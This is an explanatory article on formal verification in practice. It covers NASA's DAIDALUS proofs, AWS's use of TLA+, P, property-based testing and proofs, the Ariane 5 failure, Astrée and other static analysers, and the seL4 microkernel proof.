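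NASA still plans to use model checking for autonomous spacecraft. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) proposes using it while the Gateway lunar station is in operation, to work out how the station would respond to commands from the ground.

Exhaustive search would not work for DAIDALUS, Langley's software for keeping drones away from other aircraft, because positions and speeds vary continuously and so there is no finite list of states. NASA researchers instead verified its core algorithms in PVS, a proof assistant. The algorithms use a mathematical definition of "well clear", the separation that aircraft must keep. For a family of possible definitions, the researchers proved that two aircraft always get the same answer about whether they are well clear, and that aircraft flying straight lose separation during at most one stretch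 of time. According to NASA slides, such properties helped rule out two of three proposed definitions. The proofs therefore improved the specification before it became part of an industry standard, DO-365.

The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Technology Transfer of Detect-and-AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* (2025) lists UPS's delivery drones and the US Naval Air Systems Command among the software's users. Users have to handle some of what the proofs don't cover. According to NASA's documentation, the software assumes that other aircraft will not manoeuvre, and any filtering of sensor data must be done by the program that uses DAIDALUS.

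The proofs also use real numbers, which have unlimited precision, so they do not guarantee code that rounds its results, as Ferreira points out. NASA's *Releases* (2019) lists bugs of this kind. In one, which NASA fixed in 2017, the code failed to treat 180° and −180° as equal and wrongly labelled a range of headings that would lead to a conflict. Another, fixed in 2019, could make the range of suggested recovery manoeuvres slightly too wide.

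## Combining several methods at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, databases and computing power from data centres where some machine is always failing. Its engineers have used formal methods since 2011, choosing different ones for designs, code and security boundaries. Nearly all the evidence comes from Amazon's own staff, who have published bug counts but not what the bugs would have cost.

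### Modelling designs in TLA+

AWS services store copies of data on several machines, and the algorithms that keep those copies consistent must cope with crashes, lost messages and restarts in any order. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, argue that people badly underestimate how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur at this scale. By 2013 the storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion event would have happened about every 15 minutes.

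The engineers chose TLA+, a specification language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification describes the steps a system can take, the failures it may encounter and the properties it must satisfy. A model checker called TLC then searches the reachable states, much as Spin does. Some engineers prefer to write in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language, and have a tool translate it into TLA+.

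The first big success was DynamoDB, a database launched in 2012. Tim Rath, who designed its replication system, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run long stress tests and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early designs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten eight-core machines, found a bug that could lose data. The shortest sequence of events leading to it had 35 steps.

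Testing would struggle to reach such a bug. If only three things could happen at each step, there would be 3³⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, possible sequences, and a machine trying a million a second would need about 1,600 years to get through them. More than one sequence may trigger the bug, so the real odds of finding it are somewhat better. TLC needs less work because, like Spin, it explores each state only once. But it can do this only for a system of limited size, so its result is strong evidence about larger systems rather than a proof.

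Newcombe and colleagues list results for six components:

| System | Component | Specification, in lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | Three bugs, needing up to 35 steps |
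| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | One bug, and a check of an aggressive optimisation |

TLC missed the bug because the specification didn't include a liveness property for that data structure. A safety property rules out something bad, such as losing data, while a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request.

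One S3 case allows a rough comparison with testing. The team already knew that an algorithm contained a subtle bug, which several reviews had missed and which surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and writing a specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. It then found that the fix, which the team had reviewed, didn't work.

All of this concerns designs. Newcombe and his coauthors tell colleagues who ask that they do not know whether the code implements the verified design.

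### From design models to production logs

Many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019 the company has developed another language, P, in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that the teams behind S3, DynamoDB and several other major services now use P.

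The S3 team used P for one of its riskiest changes. Until 2020, a program that replaced a file and immediately read it back might receive the old version. AWS wanted every read to return the latest write, which required difficult changes to the index that S3 uses to find its data. Engineers modelled the new protocol in P, and model checking exposed several design bugs early, though Brooker and Desai don't say how many. They add that the checks gave the team enough confidence to include risky optimisations.

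In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which partly closes the gap between design and code. It takes logs from the real system, during tests or in production, and checks whether the P model allows the recorded events. Suppose a log shows that S3 confirmed version 2 of a file and that a later read returned version 1. The model of the new protocol doesn't allow this sequence, so PObserve would report a violation. Like NASA's runtime monitors, it checks only runs that have happened. Its advantage is that engineers can reuse the specification they wrote for the design check.

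### Checking ShardStore against simpler programs

ShardStore is the program that stores S3's data on individual disks. It has about 44,000 lines of Rust and changes often, so Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues considered a full proof impractical (*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, 2021). They instead used lightweight formal methods, the partial use of formal specifications without a full proof. For each component they wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that offers the same operations. ShardStore's index, for example, is a tree that it keeps partly in memory and partly on disk and reorganises in the background. The index's reference model is a hash table, which pairs each name with a value. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

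A property-based test generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to both programs and compares the results. Engineers run tens of millions of sequences before every deployment. If the choices were purely random, most sequences would be wasted because reads would almost never use a name from an earlier write. The generator therefore picks names already in use more often, along with data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. When a test fails, a tool shortens the sequence by removing operations as long as the test still fails. It cut one failing sequence from 61 operations with nine crashes to six operations with one crash.

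Crashes need a looser comparison, because a crash is allowed to lose the most recent writes. ShardStore tracks whether each write has safely reached the disk, and the tests simulate crashes to check two rules. If ShardStore reported a write as safe before a crash, the data must be readable afterwards. After a normal shutdown, ShardStore must report every write as safe. Without the second rule, a program that never reported anything as safe would pass the tests.

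One of the bugs these tests found involved the format in which ShardStore stores data. Each chunk of data begins with a fixed two-byte marker and a random identifier, and ends with the same identifier. The bug required the following events:

1. A chunk is slightly too long for one disk page, so the last bytes of its closing identifier spill onto the next page.
2. A crash loses the second page but not the first.
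3. After restarting, ShardStore writes a new chunk at the start of the second page, putting the new chunk's marker where the lost bytes used to be.
4. By chance, the marker matches the lost bytes, so the damaged chunk looks complete.
5. A clean-up process accepts the damaged chunk, skips the new one because the two overlap, and frees the space. The new chunk is gone.

If exactly two bytes spill over, the match in step 4 has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. The developer found the bug by running the tests locally, before submitting the change for review.

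To check tasks that run at the same time, the engineers used model checkers that execute the real code. One of them, Loom, tries every interleaving of the tasks' steps, but only for small pieces of code. For larger tests, some with more than a million steps, they built Shuttle, which samples interleavings at random and so can miss bugs.

These methods stopped 16 problems from reaching production: five in ordinary behaviour, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. The crash bugs alone would not have lost customers' data, since S3 keeps copies on several machines, but rebuilding a failed machine's data puts a heavy load on the others.

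Two specialists worked full-time on the checks for nine months, and a third specialist did so for three months. At the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier, their work cost a little under $440,000. The models and checks come to about 8,900 lines, a fifth the size of the implementation. ShardStore's own engineers have since taken over most of the work on them.

Bornholt and colleagues know of one bug that the checks should have caught but missed. The tests all used a very large cache, so they rarely reached the code that runs when data is not in the cache. A reviewer found the bug by reading that code, and the tests also caught it once engineers made the cache smaller. The team now measures which code its tests reach, but it does not test crashes and concurrency together, or what happens when a disk fills up.

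Sometimes an existing, simpler program can be used to check a more complex one. AWS runs random queries on a version of its Aurora database that splits data across machines, and compares the answers with those of the ordinary version.

### Proof at security boundaries

Brooker and Desai consider full proof worth the great effort it takes at critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may see which data. Cedar, released in 2023, is a language for writing policies that set such permissions. The team first wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proof, and proved that it has various security properties. One such property might be that Cedar refuses every request that no policy permits.

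Customers run a separate, faster implementation in Rust, which the proof does not cover. The team checks it against the formal model by differential testing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that sends millions of random requests and policies to both the model, by then written in Lean, and the Rust program. Any disagreement exposes a bug. The method resembles ShardStore's, except that the Cedar engineers have also proved properties of the model. Some parts of the Rust program, such as the parser that reads policies, have no model, so the team tests their properties directly.

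AWS also analyses the policies that customers write. According to AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, S3 uses a tool called Zelkova to assure customers about the security of their data. Zelkova translates a policy into formulas for an SMT solver, which can search for any request that the policy would wrongly allow.

Firecracker runs the virtual machines behind AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares its hardware with others. The customer's software inside it, called the guest, may be hostile, and it communicates with simulated disks and network cards. Firecracker's engineers use Kani to check Firecracker's code for handling this communication and the code that limits each guest's share of disk and network traffic. Kani's developers (2023) reported that 27 harnesses run on every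 code change and take about 15 minutes.

AWS reports five bugs in the traffic limiter. The most serious let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. A sixth bug let a guest crash Firecracker at start-up by placing a message queue over memory reserved for controlling devices. Brooker and Desai write that the proved properties hold "no matter what the guest attempts to do". Delmas and colleagues are more careful and say that Kani's guarantees depend on how much each harness covers.

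AWS's most ambitious proof concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine. A hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. AWS's hypervisor contained device drivers and business logic as well as the code that kept the virtual machines apart, which made it very hard to verify. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that engineers moved the isolation into a small separate program, the engine, and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' data. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must now use the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data.

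The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and verified it in Isabelle. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced the project in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and about 330,000 when AWS released the engine in 2026. One specification covers a virtual processor's request to switch itself on when it is already running. The engine must return the error "already on" and change nothing else. Stating even this precisely takes a long formula.

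The engineers used noninterference to prove confidentiality. Suppose two machines look identical to an observer but hold different secrets. Noninterference requires that they still look identical after any step. A program that sets a public value to 1 whenever the secret is 1 fails this test, because the observer can tell the machines apart and work out the secret. The property used for the engine makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

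In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. So far, the proof covers only part of the hypervisor's isolation engine, mainly the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing attached devices and the virtual interrupt controller among the remaining work. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Because attacks such as Spectre exploit timing, buyers should ask whether the hardware model includes it. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

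### Faster code

Formal methods have also let AWS engineers make changes that would otherwise have been too risky. Aurora needed two network round trips to commit a transaction across several machines. By modelling the protocol in P and TLA+, engineers found a way to do it in 1.5 without giving up any safety property.

Another team sped up RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, on Amazon's Graviton 2 processor. Throughput rose by up to 94%, which nearly halves the processor time for the same work. The team proved the optimised code correct in HOL Light, the proof assistant that Harrison used for Intel's division routines. The break-even calculation should include gains like these, because they can pay for a proof even if it finds no bugs.

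### Metastable failures

In 2015 Newcombe and colleagues described a kind of failure that they did not know how to model. A brief slowdown makes some requests time out, the senders retry, and the extra load slows the system further. Engineers now call this a "metastable failure" if it continues after the original cause has gone.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Each sender gives up after a timeout and tries up to three more times. If a short fault makes every request time out, the server receives 320 requests a second. It spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up, so new ones time out as well. Even after the fault ends, the server can't catch up until the original load falls below 25 requests a second, because each request is being sent four times.

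No step in this sequence violates the server's logic. Engineers could specify a maximum response time, but AWS's networks and disks don't guarantee one, so no realistic model would satisfy the specification. Brooker and Desai rank metastable failures among the main causes of cloud outages. AWS now studies these failures by simulation, sometimes reusing its TLA+ and P models. The simulations produce statistics about response times, not guarantees, and Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage.

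### The October 2025 outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. The fault was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs. The Planner regularly produces new lists of addresses, called plans, and three copies of the Enactor apply them. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

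| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor | DynamoDB's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is new, then suffers long delays | | An earlier plan |
| 2 | | Applies a much newer plan | The newest plan |
| 3 | Applies its plan, which is now old | Starts deleting old plans | The old plan |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

The empty entry also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

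In the Remote Agent's deadlock, too, a program checked a condition and acted on it after another program had changed it. At AWS, repeating the check in the same indivisible step as the update would have kept the old plan out. A model checker can find such a fault if the model includes the clean-up process and lets an Enactor stall after its check. AWS does not mention in its account whether anyone had modelled this software, so the outage is not evidence for or against the company's use of formal methods. Control-plane software like this, which manages a service instead of handling customers' requests, is hard to check. Brooker discusses this difficulty in The BugBash podcast's *Scaling Correctness*, and ShardStore's reference models are also incomplete for the control plane.

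Engineers had restored the DNS entries by 2:25 in the morning, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, partly because of a further problem in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software had lost contact with many of its physical servers and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely matches the description of a metastable failure.

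The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 the software had regained contact with every server. Proving the DNS software correct could have prevented the trigger that night, but anything else that cut off so many servers at once might have caused the same collapse. AWS has since promised to fix the race condition, test EC2's recovery process at scale, and limit new work in another part of EC2 based on queue length.

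## Ruling out crashes in existing code with static analysis

Most of the methods used at NASA and AWS require engineers to write a model or a specification first. Showing that a program cannot crash requires neither, because the programming language already defines which operations are errors, such as dividing by zero or storing a number in a space too small for it. Sound static analysis can therefore check existing code for all such errors, but it also raises false alarms that people have to deal with.

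### The Ariane 5 overflow

An error of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement shut down at almost the same time. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), their software had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, was too large. One unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

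The software came from Ariane 4, which flew a different path with lower horizontal speeds. The faulty calculation was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification, so no test of the units used it.

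A sound analyser would probably have raised an alarm at the conversion, but the engineers already knew about the risk and had dismissed it. An analyser also relies on people to supply the range of each input, and if they had given it Ariane 4's speeds, it might well have proved the conversion safe.

### Analysing a loop by hand

Sound analysers of this kind use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Instead of running a program on particular values, the analyser runs it on descriptions that cover many values at once. The simplest description is an interval. Take this loop:

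```
i := 0
k := 100
while i < 100:
    i := i + 1
    k := k - 1
```

The analyser needs intervals that contain `i` and `k` every time the program reaches the top of the loop.

| Step | i | k |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [100, 100] |
| After one pass | [1, 1] | [99, 99] |
| Join with the start | [0, 1] | [99, 100] |
| Widening | [0, ∞] | [−∞, 100] |
| After another pass | [1, 100] | [−∞, 99] |
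| Join with the start | [0, 100] | [−∞, 100] |

The join of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains both. With joins alone, the analyser would need 100 rounds to settle the interval for `i` and would never settle the one for `k`, whose lower bound would drop by 1 every round. Widening speeds this up by moving any bound that is still changing to infinity. The analyser then checks the result with another pass. The test `i < 100` cuts `i` to [0, 99], so adding 1 gives at most 100. The new intervals lie inside the widened ones, so further passes can't produce values outside them, and the analyser can keep the tighter bound of 100 for `i`.

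Nothing in the loop tests `k`, so its lower bound remains at −∞. The analyser warns that `k - 1` may fall below the smallest integer the machine can hold. This is a false alarm, because `k` stops at 0.

A more precise description, called the octagon domain, removes the alarm by also recording limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. At the start, `i + k = 100`. Each pass adds 1 to `i` and subtracts 1 from `k`, so the sum never changes. Since `i` is at most 100, `k` is at least 0. But the analysis time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so an analyzer cannot use one octagon for all the variables in a large program.

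### Soundness and false alarms

Results in logic from the 1930s imply that no automatic method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it contains a run-time error. An analyser that always finishes must therefore sometimes miss errors or raise false alarms. It can reduce false alarms by reporting only likely errors, but then a clean result no longer proves that the program is free of run-time errors.

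École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the typical false-alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 such operations, and anyone who wants a proof has to examine them all.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control code

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, a sound analyser for C programs, in November 2001. Their main target was a family of control programs that includes Airbus flight-control software. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007, first presented in 2003) describes how they started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat almost every alarm as a fault in the analyser. They traced alarms back to the point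 where the analyser had lost information, added what was missing and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms.

On the largest program, with 132,000 lines, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to three on some versions. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes. It could also record which octagons had been useful, and a later run using only those took 40 minutes.

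Several of the improvements depended on knowing how control software works. Some counters increase at most once per clock tick, so they cannot overflow if the flight is short enough. One Airbus analysis assumed at most 3.6 million ticks, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick. Another improvement tracked how true-or-false variables relate to numeric ones. The code often stored the result of a test such as "x is zero" and used it much later to decide whether to divide by x, but the original analyser did not keep track of the connection between the stored result and x.

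Digital filters, which smooth signals, needed new mathematics. Consider a filter that computes

new x = 1.5x − 0.7y + t,

where y is the previous value of x, and the input t lies between −1 and 1. If x and y can be anywhere between −M and M, interval analysis gives 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 as the next upper bound. This is always larger than M, so the interval keeps growing. The real values do not, because the terms partly cancel. Blanchet and colleagues' method shows that if

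x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² ≤ 37.5

holds once, it holds forever. The formula describes an ellipse that keeps x between about −13.8 and 13.8. Astrée uses a slightly larger ellipse to allow for rounding errors.

The remaining false alarms soon disappeared. In November 2003 Astrée took 1 hour 20 minutes to prove that the A340's primary flight-control software, also 132,000 lines, was free of run-time errors. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports no false alarms on three programs, the largest of which had 400,000 lines and took just under 12 hours to analyse. Airbus also used Astrée on the A380's flight-control code before the aircraft's first flight in 2005. Regulators decide separately how much such an analysis counts towards certification.

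### Why tailoring worked and what it costs elsewhere

Flight-control code is unusually repetitive. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that a tool generates most of it from diagrams, using a small library of components. Improving the analysis of one component therefore helps wherever that component appears. The code also runs on a fixed schedule and avoids recursion and requesting extra memory while running, both of which make analysis much harder.

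Even so, Airbus engineers needed help from Astrée's developers. In *Astrée*, the same two engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe analysing another control program of about 200,000 lines, which took six hours per run. The first run produced 467 alarms. One common component made the computed ranges grow by a factor of 200 or more each time the program used it, and no available setting could prevent this. The developers added an option to widen less often, which reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then had Astrée analyse a table-lookup function separately for each position in the table, which reduced them to 11.

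At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real error. The program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum. Both could have dropped to zero in between. The same kind of fault stopped the Remote Agent and DynamoDB. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

They had to examine every alarm because a real error can hide others. After reporting a possible error, Astrée analyses the rest of the program as if the error had not occurred. If x may be zero and the program computes 1/x twice, Astrée reports only the first division.

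Delmas and Souyris also tried Astrée on a program that reformats data, which was at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was built for. Astrée raised few false alarms, but removing one again required a change to the tool. They warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise, so a customer needs a supplier who will keep adapting the tool, and must show that supplier how the software works. Analyzing programs whose tasks can interrupt one another, which ANR's *INS* describes as much harder, required a new research project. The company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009.

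### Tools designed around developers

Most software companies cannot tailor an analyser to each program, and many have accepted analysers that miss some errors in exchange for reports that developers will act on.

Microsoft built its Static Driver Verifier to check only device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware. Drivers caused 85% of Windows XP crashes, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). One reason was that Windows has complicated rules for how drivers may call it. The tool checks a driver against these rules, using a model of Windows in place of the real system. It starts by tracking only a few facts, such as whether the driver holds a lock. If it finds a violation that the real code could not produce, it adds the facts needed to rule out that violation and checks again. A driver that passes can still crash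 for a reason the rules do not cover, or because Windows behaves differently from the model.

Facebook's Infer looks for crashes and other faults in mobile apps and server code. It summarises what each function requires and what it may return, then uses that summary wherever other code calls the function. When a developer changes one function, Infer need not reanalyse the whole program, so it can usually report within about 15 minutes. The summaries also let it follow long chains of calls. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it found a possible crash caused by a missing value from several calls away.

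*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that developers fixed almost none of the faults they were assigned in Infer's first deployment. The tool ran every night on the whole Android codebase, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer post its reports as comments during code review, when colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same. An earlier Facebook post put the fix rate at about 80%.

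Developers said that an overnight report interrupted other work and often concerned code they no longer worked on. During review, they were already thinking about the code. The overnight reports covered old faults as well as new ones, and people may be more willing to fix a fault they have just introduced, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the difference is so large that anyone buying an analyser should ask when and where developers will see its reports.

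Infer's developers also gave up on building a tool to prove that Android code contained no data races, in which two tasks use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Facebook's Android engineers needed help sooner, so the team released a simpler tool, RacerD, that can miss races. Under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD is guaranteed to report only real races, which is the reverse of Astrée's guarantee. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD's reports in the year to March 2018.

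Facebook's Zoncolan looks for security bugs by following untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, to places where it could do harm. For example, it can catch a fault that would let an attacker put a misleading address into a form, so that submitting the form deletes the user's account. Zoncolan's developers accept more false alarms than Infer's, because a missed fault could expose private data and security specialists can sort the reports. Zoncolan analyses more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes and found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected. The company knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, and the number still undiscovered is unknown.

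### Use in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has since retired its driver verifier. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* names CodeQL as the main replacement. Engineers write CodeQL queries that search code for known kinds of error. *SDV Deprecation Announcement* says that CodeQL works on more driver projects and makes new checks easier to create. Static analysis is still compulsory for some drivers. In the forum post *Lost in CodeQL Land when setting up my VM lab*, a developer reports that certification tests for Windows 11, updated in February 2026, require it.

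Sound analysis without tailoring still produces far too many warnings. Li, Lam and colleagues ran several free tools on C++ code at the defence company BAE Systems, whose engineers did not want to learn a specification language (*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, 2026). The tools produced more than 160,000 warnings, most of them from IKOS, which uses abstract interpretation. At five minutes per warning and 1,700 working hours a year, reading them all would take nearly eight person-years and cost about $2 million at the rate assumed earlier for Intel's proofs.

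On a small file with several known bugs, IKOS gave 17 warnings and Infer gave none. One file is weak evidence about either tool, but it shows why a clean report from a tool like Infer should not count as proof. IKOS missed a memory leak in the same file because it does not look for leaks.

### Wrong answers without crashes

A program that never crashes can still be wrong, like the midpoint function that ignored b. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a rate limiter, whose output follows its input but can change only by a limited amount at each step. For inputs between −128 and 128, Astrée proves that the output stays between −261 and 261, which is enough to rule out an overflow. A program that copied its input to its output would also pass this check, even though it wouldn't limit how fast the output changes.

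Engineers can add their own conditions for Astrée to check, such as a maximum change per step, but these conditions are part of a specification, which may be wrong. The Ariane 5 units, for example, shut down after the overflow as their specification required.

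## Proving a whole operating-system kernel correct

Proving functional correctness takes far more work than proving the absence of crashes. In July 2009, researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA proved the functional correctness of seL4's C code, the first such proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel.

### A kernel designed for proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It can write to any memory, so one fault can crash or expose every program on the machine. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, ten million lines would contain at least 10,000 bugs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single run of an AI system that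 confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel through which a local user could gain extra privileges.

A microkernel keeps only the services that need full privilege, such as dividing up memory, switching between threads (running tasks) and passing messages. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the operations the program may perform on it.

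The proof was feasible partly because seL4 limits concurrency, as well as being small. If an interrupt could arrive at any moment, the proof would have to show that every interrupt handler preserves whatever the interrupted code relies on. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The proof also assumes a single processor core, so two kernel calls never run at once.

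The team first wrote the kernel in Haskell and ran real programs on this prototype in a hardware simulator. A tool translated the prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle, and programmers rewrote it by hand in C for speed. They avoided C features that the proof did not support, such as `goto` and pointers to local variables. According to the *seL4* paper, the design and both versions took 2.2 person-years, while another team had needed about six for a comparable kernel.

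The kernel is also fast. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a related kernel. The 224-cycle figure came from optimised C code that the proof did not yet cover in 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that they later verified this code.

### From specification to machine code

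The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the one before. The sizes are those of 2009.

| Layer | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel call does | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it, with its algorithms and data structures | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
| C code | The program itself | 8,700 lines of C |

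Refinement proofs connect neighbouring layers. Write R(σ, s) if the abstract state σ matches the detailed state s. For every operation, the team proved:

If R(σ, s) holds and the detailed layer can move from s to s′, then the abstract layer can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two layers start in matching states, the detailed one can therefore never do anything the abstract one forbids. Between kernel calls, the model lets programs change their own memory in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

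Suppose threads A and B have priority 5, thread C has priority 3, and a program calls the kernel to raise C's priority to 7. The abstract specification lets the kernel run any ready thread, whatever its priority, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification keeps a queue for each priority and searches from the highest down, so C must move from queue 3 to queue 7, where the search will find it first. In the C code, each queue is a list in which every thread's record points to the records before and after it. The code unlinks C from one list, links it into the other and stores the new priority.

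The call must preserve several invariants. Neighbours in a list must point to each other, every item in a queue must be a thread's record, and a queued thread must be in the queue for its priority. These invariants can fail briefly while C moves, which is safe because no interrupt handler can run in the meantime. Every other kernel operation must preserve them too, since a stray write anywhere could corrupt a list. Proving such invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof.

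The scheduling part of the abstract specification allows running C, but it would also allow a scheduler that only ever ran the idle thread. Only the executable specification, which is longer, requires the highest-priority thread to run first, so anyone relying on priorities has to read it.

The hardest invariants concern the reuse of memory. Before the kernel turns free memory into a new object, it must know that nothing still refers to an old object there, and searching the whole memory would be slow. The kernel keeps a record of which capabilities come from which others, and checks only that the capability for the free memory has no descendants. The proof shows why this quick check is enough:

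1. Every object in use has a capability somewhere.
2. A capability to an object inside the free region must descend from the region's capability. If there are no descendants, the region contains no object in use.
3. If one object refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second to the first. An object that is not in use therefore has no forgotten references pointing to it.

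The team proved more than 150 invariants in all.

The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. By 2014, a tool could use SMT solvers to compare the compiled machine code with the C code automatically. It checks each compiled kernel instead of proving the compiler correct. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists this result for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

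### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that follows its specification exactly can still fail to keep programs apart if the specification allows it. Further proofs therefore show that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authority) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without authority).

The integrity result carries over to the C code by refinement. Confidentiality is harder because refinement can destroy it. If a specification lets the scheduler pick either A or B, code that picks A when a secret bit is 1 and B when it is 0 satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. To protect confidentiality, seL4 groups programs into domains and gives each domain a fixed turn on the processor. Developers once had to build a single schedule into the kernel, but since version 15.0.0 a system can change schedules, for example to give virtual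 machines longer turns while they start up.

The integrity and confidentiality results both depend on how engineers set up the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity requires isolated components to have no write access to each other, and that confidentiality holds between domains, not between every pair of threads. In some configurations, a verified start-up program hands out capabilities according to a written description.

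### Effort and defects

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the whole project at about 25 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel. It did not cover any of the 600 lines of assembly.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, roughly the same as Intel's Core i7 project. About 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into work specific to seL4. The team estimated that it could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years.

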